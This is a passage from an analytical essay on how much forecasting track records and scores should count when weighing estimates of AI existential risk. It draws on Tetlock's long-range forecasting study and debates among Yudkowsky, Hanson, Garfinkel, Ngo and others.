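Few public figures have even 37 resolved AI forecasts with probabilities attached. Yudkowsky and Christiano each got one from the Olympiad bet, and Todd checked five of his own. Kurzweil made 147 predictions for 2009, but without probabilities. Even a forecaster as good as Anna who had answered all 64 yes-or-no AI questions that Metaculus counted in 2023 would expect to lead Ben by less than one standard error.

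AI questions are also far from independent. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 340 questions are worth about ten, and no number of questions can ever be worth more than ten. A forecaster who has done well on a hundred questions from the same two years may have been right about one thing.

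Forecasting skill does exist, though, and researchers can often detect it sooner than this example suggests, because real forecasters differ by more than Anna and Ben do. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast world events in a competition run by a US intelligence research agency. Once 20 questions had resolved, the volunteers' past accuracy predicted their later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge did. But until about 40 had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did.

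A further problem is that organisers pick superforecasters for their scores, and contest winners have usually been lucky as well as good. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group that had itself volunteered. The fair test is how they do after being picked, and people who have forecast well do tend to keep doing so. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the success of superforecasters as a group, but it could easily explain one commentator's good year.

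### From short questions to long ones

The questions in the 2018 competition lasted 68 days on average, while forecasts of AI doom often run to 2100. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few people have a public record of scored forecasts made more than about a year ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many older forecasts are too vague to judge. This is partly why Open Philanthropy found it hard to learn from the results of a study it commissioned on long-range forecasts.

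It isn't even clear how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* used data from Metaculus and from PredictionBook, a site where people log predictions. On both, forecasts of a given question became more accurate as its resolution approached. But questions that took longer to resolve were not clearly harder to forecast. People probably ask different kinds of questions about the distant future, including many about unlikely events, which are easy to score well on.

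The best evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which fell due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored them. Specialists and other well-informed people had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years:

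| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Rise in score per extra year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, where errors grew two and a half times as fast.

Errors grow partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions resolved yes within five years, and five did within 25. Someone who knew those base rates and always gave them as the forecast would have scored 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25, a rise of 0.08. The forecasters' scores rose by only about 0.04, so compared with the base rate, they did no worse at 25 years than at five.

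This is encouraging for long-range forecasting but supports the argument from scores only indirectly. Tetlock and colleagues compared groups of people and did not test whether individuals with good five-year scores also had good 25-year scores. The groups were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and people could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero. The results also depend on whether an unlikely catastrophe happened. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if there had been a nuclear war, the specialists' advantage disappeared, which makes the ranking an unreliable guide to who is right about catastrophes.

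In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 makes a more modest case for short-term questions, comparing people who are well calibrated on AI questions three years ahead with people who are not. Both groups may do no better than chance on 30-year questions, but anyone who does better is more likely to come from the first group, and the second group may do worse than chance. This seems right, so a good short-term score is a reason to consult a forecaster, though not to adopt their estimate.

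### From other subjects to AI

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on using AI to make forecasts, says earlier research shows that superforecasters' ability in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to others. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament fits this, since its superforecasters had no advantage over the experts on AI.

A common objection to trusting AI experts instead is that experts exaggerate the dangers they study because it makes their work seem important. Tetlock and colleagues expected to find this with nuclear weapons. Both specialists and non-specialists overestimated how many countries would acquire them, but the specialists did so by less. A result from a handful of specialists in one subject can't show that AI researchers are free of the bias, but it does mean that people shouldn't discount the researchers' estimates by assuming they have it.

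Skill at one kind of AI question may not carry over to another. Nearly all scored AI forecasts are about what AI can do or how much money it makes, so a good record on them supports a forecaster's view of when AGI will arrive much more than their view of what would happen afterward.

### From a record to a probability of doom

Accurate and inaccurate participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had similar views on extinction, so giving more weight to the accurate ones would hardly have changed the overall estimate.

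Forecasters with good records also disagree about AI risk. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a large gap between the risk estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and those of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that also has a strong record. The commenter guesses that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology. Those may be good reasons to prefer Samotsvety's estimate, but forecasting scores don't measure them.

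In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group, all subject experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

Ordinary forecasting questions don't test whether someone can tell such small probabilities apart. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 0.1% chance each and none happens, the result favours a true rate of 0.1% over one of 1% by only 15 to one. Small differences also add up over long periods. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% annual chance of nuclear war becomes 63% over a century if the years are independent. An annual chance of 0.1% becomes about 10%. Two people who gave these annual chances for AI doom would disagree widely about the risk over a century, but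 ten years of survival would favour the lower estimate by only 1.1 to one.

### Poor and missing scores

People also use the argument in reverse, dismissing a forecaster's warnings because the forecaster has a poor record or none. This depends on the same assumptions about luck, long horizons and other subjects.

The lack of a track record is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, because few people have one. Suppose that, among public commentators, 90% of good forecasters and 98% of bad ones have never had their forecasts scored. Learning that a commentator has no scores would then multiply the odds that they are a bad forecaster by only 1.09. It should count for more if the commentator claims to be better than people who do publish forecasts, since they could test that claim by publishing their own. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that forecasting on Metaculus takes a lot of time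 and earns only points.

A short losing record can be equally uninformative. One commenter on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* found a registry in 2022 showing that Yudkowsky had lost two bets and won none. One bet was at even odds, and in the other he risked 1 to win 20. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who thought both bets exactly fair would lose both 48% of the time. Another commenter noted in his favour that he had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year, but a single well-timed purchase proves about as little.

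Confident misses are more informative than tentative ones, so Yudkowsky's 95% forecast about nanotechnology hurts his credibility more than his two lost bets do, even allowing for how Garfinkel selected it. The miss is a reason to discount his confidence, but it can't show that his reasons for fearing AI are wrong, and people can examine those reasons directly.

### What counts as a track record

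In a May 2022 post, Jotto999 wrote that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting track record. Kokotajlo called this an unfair exaggeration of the quotations in the post, and Jotto999 changed the word to "implied".

Kokotajlo's defence was only partial. He thought Yudkowsky believed his own judgement about AGI was better than that of Metaculus users, which is different from claiming a better record. Kokotajlo believed the same of himself, though he admitted that he had little record and would probably do worse than Metaculus on other subjects. He also agreed that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either of them. His position is consistent, but it gives other people no reason to rate his judgement as highly as he does.

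Yudkowsky answered by claiming a successful prediction. In April, after the Metaculus date for AGI had moved about five years closer, he had publicly asked what the site would forecast in three years. He said this implied that the date would move again, and within a month it did. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, replied that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten it. A user called artifex added that the prediction was too easy, because the date was so volatile that it would almost certainly move five years closer at some point in the next three years. The same user expected it to move five years further away at some point too. Both happened, as the date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later back to 2038.

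A month after Jotto999's post, Garfinkel published his criticism of Yudkowsky's early forecasts, and Jotto999 shared it on Twitter. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that Jotto999 accepted only numerical forecasts, like those on Metaculus, as evidence that Yudkowsky had been right, but accepted loosely worded predictions as evidence that he had been wrong. Bensinger preferred the wide sense of "track record", in which the chemist Linus Pauling's record includes both his discoveries and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. He thought that even a hundred scored forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would supply only 1–10% of the evidence about how well someone reasons about AGI.

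Jotto999 replied that neither side had a real forecasting record, but that critics may point out where someone seems to have been wrong if that person suggests they have been anticipating events well. Otherwise, pundits who avoid numbers could never be criticised. That is a fair defence of sharing the post, but Bensinger is right that the same standard must apply to successes and failures. If loosely worded predictions like the nanotechnology forecast count against Yudkowsky, then his early insistence that AGI would matter should count in his favour.

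### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky's best-known claim to a record in the wide sense is that he came off better than Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate, which was mainly about whether a small group's AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. Christiano, Kokotajlo and a commenter named Zack Davis went back over the debate in the discussion of Jotto999's post:

| Issue | Who looked better in 2022 | Reason |
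|---|---|---|
| How soon AGI would come | Yudkowsky | Hanson's method had suggested about 300 years |
| Whether general methods would beat specialised ones | Yudkowsky | General methods had worked unusually well |
| Whether AI would use Cyc's hand-entered facts before it could use ordinary writing | Yudkowsky | Language models learned from ordinary writing |
| Whether simulated human brains would come before AGI | Probably Yudkowsky | AI was advancing and brain simulation was not |
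| Whether a small team could take over the world | Hanson | AI projects were costing billions of dollars |
| Whether AI would pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance | Hanson | It had stayed mediocre for a long time in many fields |

Hanson had reached his estimate of 300 years by asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, had answered 5% for reasoning by analogy. Christiano tried ten of her letter puzzles on an OpenAI model, and it got nine right.

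The argument about small teams was harder to settle. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Christiano answered that neither model was close to taking over the world, and that the people and money required were growing quickly. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. The count did more to settle the point than rereading the debate had, because it tested what was in effect a small forecast.

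Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's views had held up better overall, but that Yudkowsky had no clear advantage on the main issue. Yudkowsky wins the table by four rows to two, but the last two rows matter most for judging how likely AI is to kill everyone, because they concern how sudden the danger would be and how much warning people would get.

The verdicts can also change. In mathematics, AI went from an Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 to hundreds of research manuscripts by October 2026, so a reviewer today might judge Yudkowsky more favorably in the last row. Davis warned that explaining afterwards why events fit one's views is not much harder than arguing for those views in the first place. The wide sense of "track record" includes more of what a person got right and wrong, but the reviewer has to decide how much weight to give each item.

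### Originality and calibration

Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, argued in reply to Garfinkel that calibration is the wrong thing to look for. He thought the scarce ability in a new field is coming up with important ideas before anyone else. Yudkowsky had persuaded much of a sceptical community to worry about AI, and Ngo considered this stronger evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but held that the main reason to defer to someone is to learn which arguments deserve attention, and that it matters little for this purpose if their probabilities are twice as high as they should be.

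Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky could be unusually original even if his probabilities deserved no special weight. The first person to take a theory seriously is not always the best judge of whether it is true, and may have been early only because they were too confident. He added that most people in the discussion already agreed that AI risk deserved attention, so they needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

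For that question, Garfinkel is right. Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend their career preventing pandemics that could end humanity. The work is wasted if AI is going to kill everyone anyway, so it is worth 95 times as much if the chance of AI doom is 5% than if it is 99%. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, made a similar calculation using 99.99%, which he had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's estimate, and got a factor of 10,000.

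Ngo replied that people should work out what each serious view of the world recommends and divide their effort among those recommendations, rather than combine probabilities in this way. Someone who gives Yudkowsky's view a fifth of the weight would spend about a fifth of their effort on what it recommends, whether Yudkowsky puts the probability of doom at 90% or 99%. This makes the exact probability less important, but people still have to decide how much weight to give each view, and Shah pointed out that Garfinkel's criticism was about that decision.

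Ngo also suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence before deferring to him, which is sensible but hard to do. Halving a 99% estimate gives about 50%, while halving the logarithm of the odds, another natural correction, gives about 91%. Choosing between them would require knowing how often Yudkowsky's 99% forecasts come true, and he has published far too few to tell.
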